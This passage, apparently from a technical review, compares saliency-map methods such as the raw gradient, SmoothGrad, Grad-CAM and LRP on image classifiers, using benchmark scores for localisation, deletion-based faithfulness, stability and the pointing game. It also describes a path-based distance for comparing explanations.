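| SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 5.17 | 4.43 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.510 | 5.83 | 4.95 | 1.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.543 | 5.29 | 4.52 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.664 | 6.15 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| LRP-γ | 0.711 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 0.63 |

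Localisation is the share of the absolute scores that falls inside the object's outline. Pixel flipping is a form of deletion that tracks the logit as it removes the first fifth of the pixels. Patch removal also tracks the logit but removes squares of 39 × 39 pixels. Instability is the largest relative change in the map when the test adds slight noise to the image. LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

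The raw gradient beats Grad-CAM on pixel flipping but loses to it on patch removal. The photographs, the network and the maps are the same, so the reversal comes from the measure. It also occurs on VGG-16, where the raw gradient scores 10.96 against Grad-CAM's 12.47 on pixel flipping and 6.47 against 5.64 on patch removal. This fits Zhang and McMillan's results, where the gradient's scattered scores did better on deletion than on insertion. Which method appears more faithful to these two networks therefore depends on the size of the deleted pieces.

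Other rankings are more consistent. SmoothGrad beats the raw gradient on all four measures in the table, and also does so on VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, the raw gradient ranks last on every localisation, faithfulness and stability measure in the benchmark, although the gap to the next-worst method on pixel flipping is negligible. Versions of LRP rank highest on faithfulness for that model. The evidence against using the raw gradient to predict the effect of removing parts of an image is therefore strong for this transformer and weaker for the convolutional networks.

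The other two columns do not measure faithfulness. If a classifier relies on the background, a faithful map should highlight the background, which would lower the map's localisation score. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges this, and its new method, an adaptation of LRP, illustrates the difference. The method has the best localisation on ViT-B/16, at 0.711 against 0.644 for the best existing method, but it scores 7.48 on pixel flipping, against 6.43 for AttnLRP.

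Stability is just as hard to interpret, since a method that returned the same picture for every input would be perfectly stable. On ResNet-50, slight noise can change the raw gradient's map by more than the map's magnitude, but this doesn't make the map wrong about sensitivity. The same is true of the fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues found.

A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. The benchmark tuned each adjustable method on 50 separate images, once for localisation and once for faithfulness, while the raw gradient has nothing to tune. On VGG-16, LRP-γ scored 10.07 on pixel flipping (lower is better) when tuned for localisation, only slightly better than the raw gradient's 10.96, and 7.89 when tuned for faithfulness.

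Scores in the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, depend on how finely the map divides the image. KernelSHAP, a sampling method that gives one score to each of about 80 regions, led on ViT-B/16 with 96.1%. But its highest-scoring region typically covers about a thousand pixels, and the test counts a hit if any of them is on the object. When one pixel was drawn at random from that region, KernelSHAP's hit rate fell to 83.3%, below the 87.3% for LRP-γ. The raw gradient scored 36.1% under either rule.

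*Playing the Network Backward* also proposes a distance that compares explanations by their routes through the network instead of their saliency maps. The paper treats a backward rule as a random walk from the output to the pixels, where the rule and the network together determine the probability of each step. A saliency map shows only the weighted result at the pixels, so walks that take different paths can produce similar maps. The distance compares the probabilities of whole paths and ranges from 0, when two sets of walks are identical, to 1, when they share no path.

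When the researchers randomised most of the weights of ViT-B/16, the map from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, compared with about zero for the raw gradient. But the paths behind the LRP map had changed about as much as if the two networks had been unrelated. The insensitivity that earlier randomisation tests found can therefore arise when the paths are added up into a map, even if the paths depend heavily on the weights. This doesn't make the map any more sensitive to the weights, and the map is all the user sees. The distance between the two sets of paths also doesn't establish which paths are the model's own, because the same network gives different paths under different backward rules.
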